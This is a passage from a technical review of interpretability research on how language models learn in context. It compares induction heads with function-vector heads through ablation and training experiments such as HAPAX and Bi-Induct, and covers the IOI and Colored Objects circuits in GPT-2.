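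In a control that spared heads scoring highly on both the induction and FV measures, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy little more than removing random heads. Removing FV heads still did much more harm, and the gap widened with model size. Much of the damage in the first experiment must therefore have come from the heads that score highly on both measures.

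The results were different for token-loss difference, the other measure of in-context learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing FV heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either group had no more effect than removing random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from the earlier one mainly because of the choice of measure. That explains their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured token loss, but not with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. A plausible explanation for the second disagreement is that Crosbie and Shutova did not separate induction heads from FV heads, and the two are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt did not test the abstract letter patterns on which Crosbie and Shutova found the largest drops, so induction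 heads may still matter for those.

The token-loss difference also has a weakness, because it compares a model only with itself. If an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.2 to 3.6 and at the 500th from 2.7 to 3.1, the difference stays at 0.5 even though the model has become worse at both positions. The difference can mislead in comparisons between models too. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a standard model with 36 layers and a looped model, which passes the text through some of its layers twice. The looped model improved more from early to late tokens, but its loss was still higher than the standard model's at the end of the text.

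### How far the exclusion control goes

The comparison between the two groups is somewhat uneven. The FV score measures how much a head helps with few-shot answers, while the induction score measures where a head attends in random text. FV heads were therefore more likely to matter on few-shot tasks, even though Yin and Steinhardt tested them on new ones. The more informative finding is that removing the remaining induction heads had so little effect.

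The experiment shows that most of the heads researchers would label as induction heads are not essential for these tasks, individually or jointly, as long as the strongest FV heads remain. It doesn't show that few-shot learning can do without matching and copying, because the spared FV heads have fairly high induction scores and may still do some of both. Other heads may also compensate for the missing ones, as backup heads do in the IOI task.

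Removing opposing heads together could also hide their effects. A group chosen by prefix-matching score may include both ordinary induction heads and anti-induction heads, and removing both could leave the answer almost unchanged.

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) found this kind of cancellation among candidate FV heads. The prompts contained four pairs of numbers with labels, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", followed by an unlabelled pair. The model had to infer the rule, for example that the label is A if the numbers add up to more than 7. Wang selected heads that were sensitive to the labels and sorted them into "writers", which pushed the answer towards the correct label, and "cancellers", which pushed it away.

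The outcome measure was the logit difference between the right and wrong labels. In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered this difference by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it unchanged to two decimal places, so someone who tested only the combined group would have concluded that these heads had no effect.

Removing the cancellers alone raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three Pythia models and two families of rules. But one group of cancellers supported the correct answer when Wang tested it on an antonym task. The choice of measure also mattered here. In one setting, removing both groups lowered the average logit difference by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen because large losses on some prompts can outweigh small gains on others in the average, while accuracy depends only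 on whether each answer is right.

Yin and Steinhardt's FV heads were probably mostly writers, because the score for FV heads ranks them by how much they help. Yin and Steinhardt did not sort their induction heads by how much they help, so the effects of those heads could still partly cancel each other out.

FV heads may also depend on other heads to apply the task to the items in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Google's Gemma 2 2B on patterns whose third item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, the model completed 1% of the ABA prompts correctly. Adding a function vector for the rule raised this to 86%, but only to 13% when nine retrieval heads were removed. For ABB, the vector raised accuracy from 11% to 89%, but only to 29% without the retrieval heads.

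The same experiment tested seven "symbolic induction" heads, which earlier work had found to overlap strongly with FV heads. Removing them lowered the rescued accuracy on ABA from 86% to 65% but made no difference on ABB. These heads work with abstract patterns, unlike the token-copying heads of the prefix-matching test. Still, the result suggests that a function vector can partly replace induction-like heads, and that the extent depends on the rule.

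The way a model is built, as well as its size, can change the balance between induction heads and FV heads. Kapl and colleagues trained three models with up to 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens: a standard model, a looped model and one that started shallow and grew by duplicating blocks of layers. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. FV heads remained important throughout. Growth may favour induction heads because duplicating a layer also duplicates any induction heads in it.

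### FV heads that begin as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also traced heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and strong FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high FV scores had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

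Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations for the one-way shift from induction to the FV mechanism. Induction may be an early stage that ends once a head has learned the more effective FV mechanism. This fits the one-way pattern but doesn't account for the FV heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, an FV head may combine induction with some other mechanism, and its induction score may fall only because it now performs more functions. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing FV heads with low induction scores still greatly impairs in-context learning.

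Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads appeared, long before FV heads were strong. Induction heads may therefore matter more for few-shot learning early in training than at the end. Yin and Steinhardt suggest suppressing induction heads during training to test whether FV heads need them in order to form, since ablating a finished model can't show this.

### Random walks on a grid of words

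Some tasks need only matching and copying. In one, 16 unrelated words fill a 4 × 4 grid, and the prompt lists the words along a random walk between neighboring squares, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Without being shown the grid, the model has to predict a word that is next to the current one on it.

Park and colleagues introduced the task in 2025 and found that the model's internal vectors for the words came to resemble a map of the grid. They proposed that the model builds the map and then uses it to choose the next step. Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in a post on the ICLR conference blog, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two are neighbours, so "bird" is a valid prediction whenever "apple" appears again. An induction circuit can therefore solve the task without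 a map.

Arditi measured accuracy as the total probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to valid neighbours. If "apple" has two neighbours and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, its accuracy is 0.80. Spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would give an average accuracy of about 0.19. The intact model reached about 0.90 after roughly a thousand words.

Zeroing the four strongest induction heads lowered accuracy to about 0.60, and zeroing 32 lowered it to about 0.40. With 32 random heads zeroed, accuracy was still about 0.85. Zeroing previous-token heads had an even larger effect, lowering accuracy to below 0.60 without the top two and to about 0.30 without the top 32. Accuracy also stopped improving with more context when the top previous-token heads were zeroed, whereas it kept improving when the top induction heads were. One would expect this if the model has weaker induction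 heads that can take over, but only as long as previous-token heads supply the information they match on.

The two ablations had different effects on the map. It survived the removal of 32 induction heads but not the removal of 32 previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that a previous-token head mixes each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in this task is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the vector for a word then contains a little of each of its neighbours:

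new vector for word i = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions. The results formed a clear grid when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, though the original vectors had shown no pattern.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Random vectors with so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle) starts near zero. If two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have four neighbours each, then after mixing, each word's vector contains a quarter of the other's, and their similarity rises to about 0.4. For two middle words that are diagonal to each other, it is about 0.1, because they share two neighbours. Words three or more steps apart remain near zero. Similarity now falls with distance on the grid,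 so a plot of the vectors looks like a map of the grid.

Arditi notes that real heads transform the previous word's vector instead of simply adding it, and that the model's many layers change the result further. Arditi also notes that mixing doesn't explain why the map becomes clear only late in the walk, since previous-token heads are active from the start. The ablations test only whether the model uses these heads. The argument that induction is enough comes from the structure of the task. The 32 induction heads may also include some FV heads, because Arditi did not apply an exclusion rule like Yin and Steinhardt's.

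Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried to reconcile the two accounts by removing the map. Ransome identified three directions that held most of the map across ten walks, then deleted the part of the model's activations that lay along them. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions made no difference. Removing 32 "copy heads", apparently Arditi's previous-token heads, lowered accuracy to 28%, and deleting the map directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how these heads help the model, not just a by-product.

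The post misdescribes Arditi's result by attributing the mixing to induction heads and stating that removing them destroys the map. The new experiment is still useful, but its control is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost nothing the model uses, whereas the 16 words differ most along the map directions. Deleting the map directions could make the words harder to tell apart, which would also impair an induction head's matching. A better control would delete directions that distinguish the words equally well but do not form a grid.

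An induction head's usefulness on harder sequences can depend on heads that the standard two-head description leaves out. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used sequences in which the likely next token depends on a hidden context as well as on the current token. When the experimenters zeroed the heads whose activity revealed this context most reliably, the model's predictions got worse and its induction heads attended to the right token less often. Zeroing the same number of other heads affected the predictions much less.

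### Removing one head from small models

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ran a simpler test on eight small open models. The task was to complete a repeated sequence. In each model, Saldaña Ulloa zeroed the head with the highest induction score, then separately zeroed the whole MLP block in the same layer, and compared the head's effect with that of 24 random heads. Positive numbers in the first two columns mean that the model benefited less from context. The last column is the distance from the average random head, in standard deviations:

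| Model | Effect of removing the head | Effect of removing the MLP block | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

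The head's effect was statistically significant only in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. All three have a p-value of 0.04, the smallest possible (1/25) with 24 random heads for comparison. The evidence is much stronger for OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, where the head's effect was far outside the range of the random heads' effects.

Saldaña Ulloa concludes that the MLP block matters at least as much as the head, which is true of the five models where the head's effect was not significant. In OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, removing the head did roughly 2.5 to 3 times as much harm as removing the block, and in Pythia-410M removing the block helped. The study also compares one head with an entire block, and zeroing a block can disrupt later components for reasons unrelated to copying.

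All eight models had at least one head with an induction score of 0.87 or higher, so a high score did not predict whether removing the head would matter. In GPT-2 Small, other induction heads probably compensate for the removed one, since layer 5 alone has two. Removing Pythia-70M's top induction head had one of the largest effects in the table, but the model has only 48 heads, and removing random ones also did enough damage that the induction head did not stand out.

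## Training experiments on whether induction comes first

Ablation shows which heads a finished model depends on, but as Barez and colleagues point out, it can't show that forming an induction circuit caused a capability to develop. Induction might be a necessary stage of training, even if the finished model hardly needs it. Or it might just happen to appear at about the same time as other forms of in-context learning. To find out, researchers have to change the training and see which abilities still develop.

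### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in every model with more than one layer, in a short window early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the token-loss difference jumps from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4, where it stays for the rest of training, and the training loss, which otherwise flattens out smoothly, has a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never go through it.

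They also compared predictions for the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase came up again, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction heads would produce both changes.

So far the evidence shows only that the two happen at the same time. Olsson and colleagues suggest that other heads that combine information across layers may form in the same window, and that in large models these could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. A consistent order of development wouldn't establish causation either. In Dahiya and Blondin's models, copying develops before suppression, but suppression may not depend on it. In the items-and-labels task of Muşat and colleagues,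 the induction head does cause the drop in loss, but predicting ordinary text also requires many other abilities.

Some of the evidence is causal. Mixed keys, which let a single layer do induction, also let one-layer models go through the phase change and made two-layer models go through it earlier. The appearance of induction heads and the jump in token-loss difference shifted together. But mixed keys help any mechanism that uses the preceding token, so the result can't be attributed to induction alone. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. Their ablations are also causal, but only for small models. They described their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models as correlational.

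After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Few-shot ability improves greatly with size, so this measure probably misses most of it.

Other researchers have since learned to move the window. The equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters is:

tokens seen when induction heads begin to form ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

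where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. For batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. When Aoyama and colleagues varied only how much of the text contained repeated pairs of tokens, the starting point hardly moved, but more repetition produced stronger induction heads.

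*Patterning* (2026) reports a more direct intervention in a very small language model. Giving extra weight in the loss to tokens that fit the induction pattern made induction heads form sooner and become stronger, while suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Repetition in the training data therefore causes induction heads to develop. Neither experiment tested whether few-shot learning develops without induction heads.

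### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran that test. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but its loss leaves out every token that an induction circuit could have predicted. The token at position j doesn't count if the same pair of tokens has occurred before:

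(xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) = (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for some earlier position i

In "Mr Dursley left and Mr Dursley returned", the second "Mr" counts because "and Mr" is new, but the second "Dursley" doesn't because "Mr Dursley" has already appeared.

They had first tried to block the circuit itself, but models still learned to copy as long as the loss rewarded it. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and could still repeat random sequences. When they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a 160-million-parameter model ended up with about three times as many strong induction heads as usual.

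For the main experiment, they trained two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the standard way and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. They gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and tested whether it predicted the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the standard model's. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the standard model, and this head developed gradually instead of suddenly. The HAPAX model was also worse at other copying tasks. When asked for the first of five listed words, it was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the standard model.

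Leaving out almost a third of the tokens also reduces the training signal, which might have harmed copying by itself. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of tokens left out of each text, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The loss of copying therefore comes from which tokens HAPAX leaves out rather than how many. The control run stopped at 5,000 steps, so it can't show how random masking would affect abstractive tasks later in training.

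### Abstractive tasks with and without copied answers

Şahin and colleagues tested the finished models on 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, with five examples in each prompt. In some of these tasks, many questions have the same answer. A prompt for classifying reviews by sentiment, for example, will usually contain the right label somewhere among its examples, so a model can do fairly well by copying labels. They therefore ran each task twice, the second time using only examples whose answers differed from the right one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

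| Tasks | Standard model, any examples | HAPAX model, any examples | Standard model, answer excluded | HAPAX model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering from whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
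| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The two models had nearly the same average when any examples were allowed. When the answer was excluded from the examples, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference.

The second comparison is biased in favour of the HAPAX model, because HAPAX training actively discourages copying as well as removing the reward for it. Whenever the current token has appeared before, the next token counts towards the loss only if it has never followed the current one. An exact induction match therefore gives a wrong prediction at every position that counts, and the model learns to avoid repeating itself. Consistent with this, six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the attended token less likely, compared with two of ten in the standard model.

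In a few-shot prompt, this biases the model against any answer that has already appeared, which helps when the right answer is never among the examples. On the sentiment task, excluding the right label from the examples raised the HAPAX model's accuracy from 17.4% to 36.8% and lowered the standard model's from 64.6% to 2.7%. If a task has only two labels, excluding the right one means that all five examples have the wrong label, so a model that follows them answers incorrectly.

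Tasks in which answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison. Excluding the right answer made almost no difference in the grammar and translation groups, and the HAPAX model scored higher in both. It put verbs into the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the standard model, and named 42.3% of capitals correctly, against 29.6%. The standard model may have copied answers that belonged to other examples, which could explain part of this lead. Even so, greatly reducing copying did not lower accuracy on these tasks.

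The timing also counts against induction as the trigger for abstractive learning. In two further training runs, the standard model's token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, but its accuracy with answers excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose at about the same time as the HAPAX model's. Yin and Steinhardt had seen few-shot accuracy start to rise around the time induction heads appeared, but some of that early rise may have come from copying answers in the prompt.

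Şahin and colleagues also found FV heads in the HAPAX model, and removing them hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did. Some FV heads in Pythia begin as induction heads, but evidently not all FV heads need to, because almost no head in the HAPAX model ever became a strong induction head.

### Why token-loss difference mostly tracks copying

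The later a token comes in a text, the more likely an induction head is to find an earlier match for it. Suppose 10% of tokens at the 50th position and 40% at the 500th are repeats, and copying lowers the loss on a repeated token by 1.2. Learning to copy then lowers the average loss by 0.12 at the 50th token and by 0.48 at the 500th, which adds 0.36 to the token-loss difference even if the model improves in no other way.

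Şahin and colleagues tested this by recalculating the measure on texts in which exact copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The standard model's sudden jump disappeared, and its score no longer differed significantly from the HAPAX model's. Across all texts, the HAPAX model's token-loss difference never jumped and eventually became negative. This is expected of a model that predicts repeated tokens badly, since these are more common later in a text.

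The jump Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore good evidence that models learn to copy during the phase change, but it does little to show that they also learn to do tasks from examples then.

### A stricter version and the limits of the result

HAPAX leaves only exact repeats out of the loss, so near-repeats could still provide some training in copying. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained another model, for which they also left out a token if both it and the token before it had a similarity above 0.3 to the corresponding tokens in an earlier pair. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, and accuracy on random sequences was 89% lower than the standard model's.

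Abstractive accuracy was also lower, averaging 10.9% with any examples, about half the standard model's score, and 12.8% with the answer excluded, compared with 15.1% for the standard model. The model still did better than the standard one on translation, at 7.9% against 4.3%. The lower averages could mean that abstractive learning needs a little induction, but the rule is so broad that it also discards many tokens that copying could not have predicted. A control that left out 52.5% of tokens at random would help to separate the two explanations.

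The main HAPAX model also kept some ability to copy. Its accuracy was 13.3% after 5,000 steps but only 66% below the standard model's at the end, so it apparently regained some of that ability later in training. The ability may come partly from previous-token heads, which models also use to join the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer, including a previous-token head, from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. This raised the untrained model's highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122. Weak induction can thus arise without any training in it, as long as information about the preceding token is available.

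Absolute accuracy was low on many tasks, so there was hardly any ability to preserve on them. For example, the standard model gave the right antonym 0.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 2.2%. The models were also trained for only about a seventh as many steps as a full Pythia run, and abilities that appear later in training might depend on induction in a way that the ones tested here do not.

The main comparison comes from one training run of each kind. The two further runs, which used different hardware and number formats, showed similar trends. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters did too. HAPAX scored 25.2% against the other model's 23.0% with any examples, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded. So the main finding is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it has not been tested at the scale of current models.

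### Adding practice in copying

Even if weakening induction does little harm to abstractive learning, strengthening it might help. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz call the method Bi-Induct because other models practised copying the tokens in reverse order, or a mixture of the two directions. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

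In the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced induction heads in earlier layers and in slightly more places. Sabry and Belz conclude that the method reliably strengthens induction, but at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text had higher early peaks in its induction scores. It also had 12 heads that passed their test for copying, against 6 in the model trained on forward copying. Practice in reverse copying hardly worked at any size, with a highest score of about 0.04, compared with almost 1 for forward copying in the smaller models.

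Copying exercises did not reliably improve few-shot results. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best models trained with them averaged 22.5%, 23.9% and 24.3% in order of size, compared with 22.7%, 23.6% and 24.2% for ordinary training. These averages are weak evidence because models this small probably do little better than guess on many of the benchmarks. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the methods performed about equally at the smaller sizes, but ordinary training was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

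The exercises also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. The exercises replaced some of the ordinary text, as Sabry and Belz acknowledge, so having less of it to learn from might have cancelled out a benefit from better induction.

### Present heads and necessary heads

Sabry and Belz distinguish between a mechanism that is present in a model, as high induction scores indicate, and one that the model relies on. To measure reliance, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in the average score on the 19 simpler tasks, as a percentage of the intact model's score:

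| Parameters | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | With copying exercises, induction heads removed | With copying exercises, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

At every size, removing induction heads did the most damage in the models trained only on ordinary text. But removing random heads, the control, had widely varying effects and in one case improved the score by 17%. Relative to that control, the middle-sized model trained with copying exercises lost more (14.1 points) than the one trained only on ordinary text (10.4 points). So the pattern Sabry and Belz describe is clear only at the smallest and largest sizes.

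They suggest that early practice in copying creates several heads that can stand in for one another, while ordinary training concentrates the work in fewer heads. This would explain the smaller drops, which then wouldn't necessarily show that the model relies less on the mechanism. As with the backup heads in the IOI task, the model could rely on the mechanism without relying on any single head.

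### Carrying an induction circuit into new training

Early induction helps in the two-round training of Fittschen and colleagues, which carries only a model's internal layers from the first round to the second. The first round, called pre-pretraining, can use very different data from the second. After 10 million words of English in the second round, models first trained on other English text had up to 45% lower perplexity than models that started from random weights. The reduction was up to 35% when the first round used German and up to 37% when it used Turkish.

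Knowledge of English therefore can't explain most of the benefit. A first round on sequences of grammatical labels such as noun and verb, without any words, still gave a 20% reduction, and one on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matching brackets, gave 11%. The models trained on English and on grammatical labels formed induction heads in the first round and kept them after the data changed. The model trained on brackets formed none in the first round. When Fittschen and colleagues repeated the second round three times from the same English-trained model, the induction heads were in nearly the same places each time. Without a first round, their positions had nothing in common from one run to the next.

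The researchers then copied only the circuit (the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads) from the English-trained model into a randomly initialised one. After 30 million words of training, this gave 79% of the benefit of copying the whole trained model, compared with 37% for the first layer and six random heads. In the reverse experiment, they reset the circuit to random weights and kept everything else, which left only 6% of the benefit.

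Most of the benefit disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, as the randomly initialised model caught up. After 300 million words, perplexity was 32.9 with the first round on English and 33.2 without it, a difference within the noise. The model that had started on brackets reached 32.2. An early induction circuit saves a model the time it would take to learn one, but in these experiments it did not lead to a better model in the long run. Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, so the early circuit may have had a more lasting effect on few-shot learning.

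### Learning a task that copying cannot solve

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied how a small transformer learns to identify a task from examples. They used 64 items and three tasks, each of which labelled the items differently. "Cat" might have the label 3 in one task, 7 in another and 5 in the third. Each prompt contained four labelled items from one task, followed by a new item, so an induction head would have no earlier occurrence of that item to match. The model had to identify the task from the examples and then recall the new item's label in that task.

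A model with two layers, each with one attention head, learned this in three phases, and its attention patterns changed at the start of each:

1. **Ignoring the examples.** The model looks only at the new item and guesses among its three possible labels, so accuracy is between 30% and 40%.
2. **Using the labels alone.** The first layer attends to the labels in the examples but not to the items they belong to. Accuracy rises to about 75%.
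3. **Using whole examples.** The first layer combines each label with the item before it, and the second layer attends to these combinations. Accuracy reaches 100%.

The second phase looks odd, because labels without their items seem to say little about the task. Minegishi and colleagues explained it with a simpler version that has two tasks and a different label for every item. The new item then has two possible labels. The right one can't be among the examples, because it belongs to no other item in that task, so a possible label that does appear there must be wrong. With K items, this happens with probability 4 / (K − 1), and the model has to guess the rest of the time:

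accuracy = 4 / (K − 1) + ½ × (1 − 4 / (K − 1)) = ½ + 2 / (K − 1)

This gives 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models that could use only this circuit came very close to the predicted values. They gained by ruling out a label they had seen, which is the opposite of what an induction head does.

Changing the data made the model skip phases. With 128 or 256 items, it went straight from the first phase to the third. When examples of the same item varied so much that the model could hardly memorise them, it skipped both earlier phases. The final circuit could therefore form without the earlier ones, which were useful when the data made them easy to learn.

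When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, accuracy rose smoothly even though the attention patterns changed suddenly. A smooth rise in a large model's few-shot accuracy is therefore not evidence that its circuits develop gradually.

They looked for the same arrangement in GPT-2 XL, using prompts with two labelled film reviews. Labels attended to the text of their reviews mainly in early layers, and the end of the prompt attended to the labels mainly in later ones. These measurements come from a trained model and are averaged over all the heads in each layer. These averages fit the two-step circuit, but they don't show that the model uses it.

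### Induction as a step towards general learning

HAPAX weakened induction without reliably lowering abstractive accuracy, and Bi-Induct strengthened induction without reliably raising few-shot scores. Together, these results are evidence against the idea that few-shot ability grows with the strength of a model's induction heads, at least in models with up to a few billion parameters.

These results are still compatible with a threshold, where a weak induction circuit is enough to start abstractive learning and a stronger one adds little. The HAPAX model kept some induction, and the Bi-Induct models would have formed induction heads without the extra training on induction. The strictest HAPAX model comes closest to testing this possibility, but its lower accuracy has more than one possible explanation.

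The experiment by Minegishi and colleagues is much smaller but gives clearer evidence, since their model learned to infer the task from data that never rewarded copying. The model still learned the first half of an induction circuit, in which a previous-token head combines each label with the item before it. Only the second step differed. The first half may be the part that other kinds of in-context learning need. When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from their standard model, its few-shot accuracy fell almost to zero, while the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually as they removed more of these heads. Previous-token heads also contributed more than induction heads in the experiments of Fittschen and colleagues. Copied together with the first layer, the two previous-token heads gave 64% of the benefit of the whole trained model, against 39% for the four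 induction heads.

The natural next experiment would be to prevent previous-token heads from forming, but the result would be hard to interpret. Models also use these heads to process words that span several tokens, so a model without them would probably be worse at language in general, and its few-shot accuracy could fall for that reason alone.

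## Comparing the circuits of different tasks

Two tasks can share a single component, such as a previous-token head, but they might also share larger parts of their circuits, in which several kinds of head depend on one another. If models reuse these larger parts, understanding one task explains part of another. Researchers test for this reuse by tracing the circuits of two tasks and comparing them. Most comparisons start from IOI, because Wang and colleagues worked out what each group of heads in its circuit does.

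### The IOI circuit step by step

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Sixteen of the circuit's 26 heads produce the answer in three steps:

1. **Noticing the repeated name.** At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Four induction heads, which rely on two previous-token heads, attend to the token after it, "went". Both groups write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream.
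2. **Passing this on.** At the final "to", four inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up what the first group wrote there. Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. **Copying the other name.** Three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The other ten are the eight backup heads and the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, which work by copy suppression.

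Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. To check that the name movers copy any name, they passed names through each head's OV matrix and looked at the five tokens with the highest logits. These included the original name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The inhibition heads pass the name movers information about both which name and which position to avoid, but the position matters more. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences in which the repeated name had a different position. This did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the output of the inhibition heads. Changing the name and keeping the position did less than 8% as much.

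The model kept 87% of its logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should then still perform alike. The two did so when the removed heads were random sets or whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out parts that the model can use, and any comparison based on its list of heads leaves them out too.

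### Tracing a second task in GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Small is poor at Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They traced the IOI circuit again in this model, then the circuit for Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt begins with a solved example to show the model what kind of answer to give. It might then list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil. On 1,000 prompts, the model always named one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

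They traced both circuits by path patching. The method needs two prompts with different answers, such as one that asks about the pencil and one that asks about the necklace:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every component.
2. Run the necklace prompt again, but give one early head its output from the pencil prompt. Hold the other heads at their saved values, and let only the later head under study recompute its output.
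3. Run the necklace prompt once more, changing only that later head to its value from step 2, and measure how far the logits move from "black" towards "blue".

Merullo and colleagues first looked for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on back through the model. The MLP blocks recompute their outputs throughout, so an influence that passes through them still counts as direct.

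The two circuits have the same outline:

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Mostly the same heads |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads turn them away from the repeated name | Content-gatherer heads indicate which object the question is about |
| Write the answer | Mover heads and one negative mover head | Mostly the same mover heads |

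The content-gatherer heads attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mainly to the name of the object. When Merullo and colleagues blocked this attention, accuracy fell to 35%, so the model was close to guessing among the three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium also differs from the original in GPT-2 Small, where the negative heads lower the logit of the correct name. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative mover head attends to the repeated name, "John", and lowers its logit instead. This head contributes more to the logit difference than any other, and a largely separate set of heads controls it.

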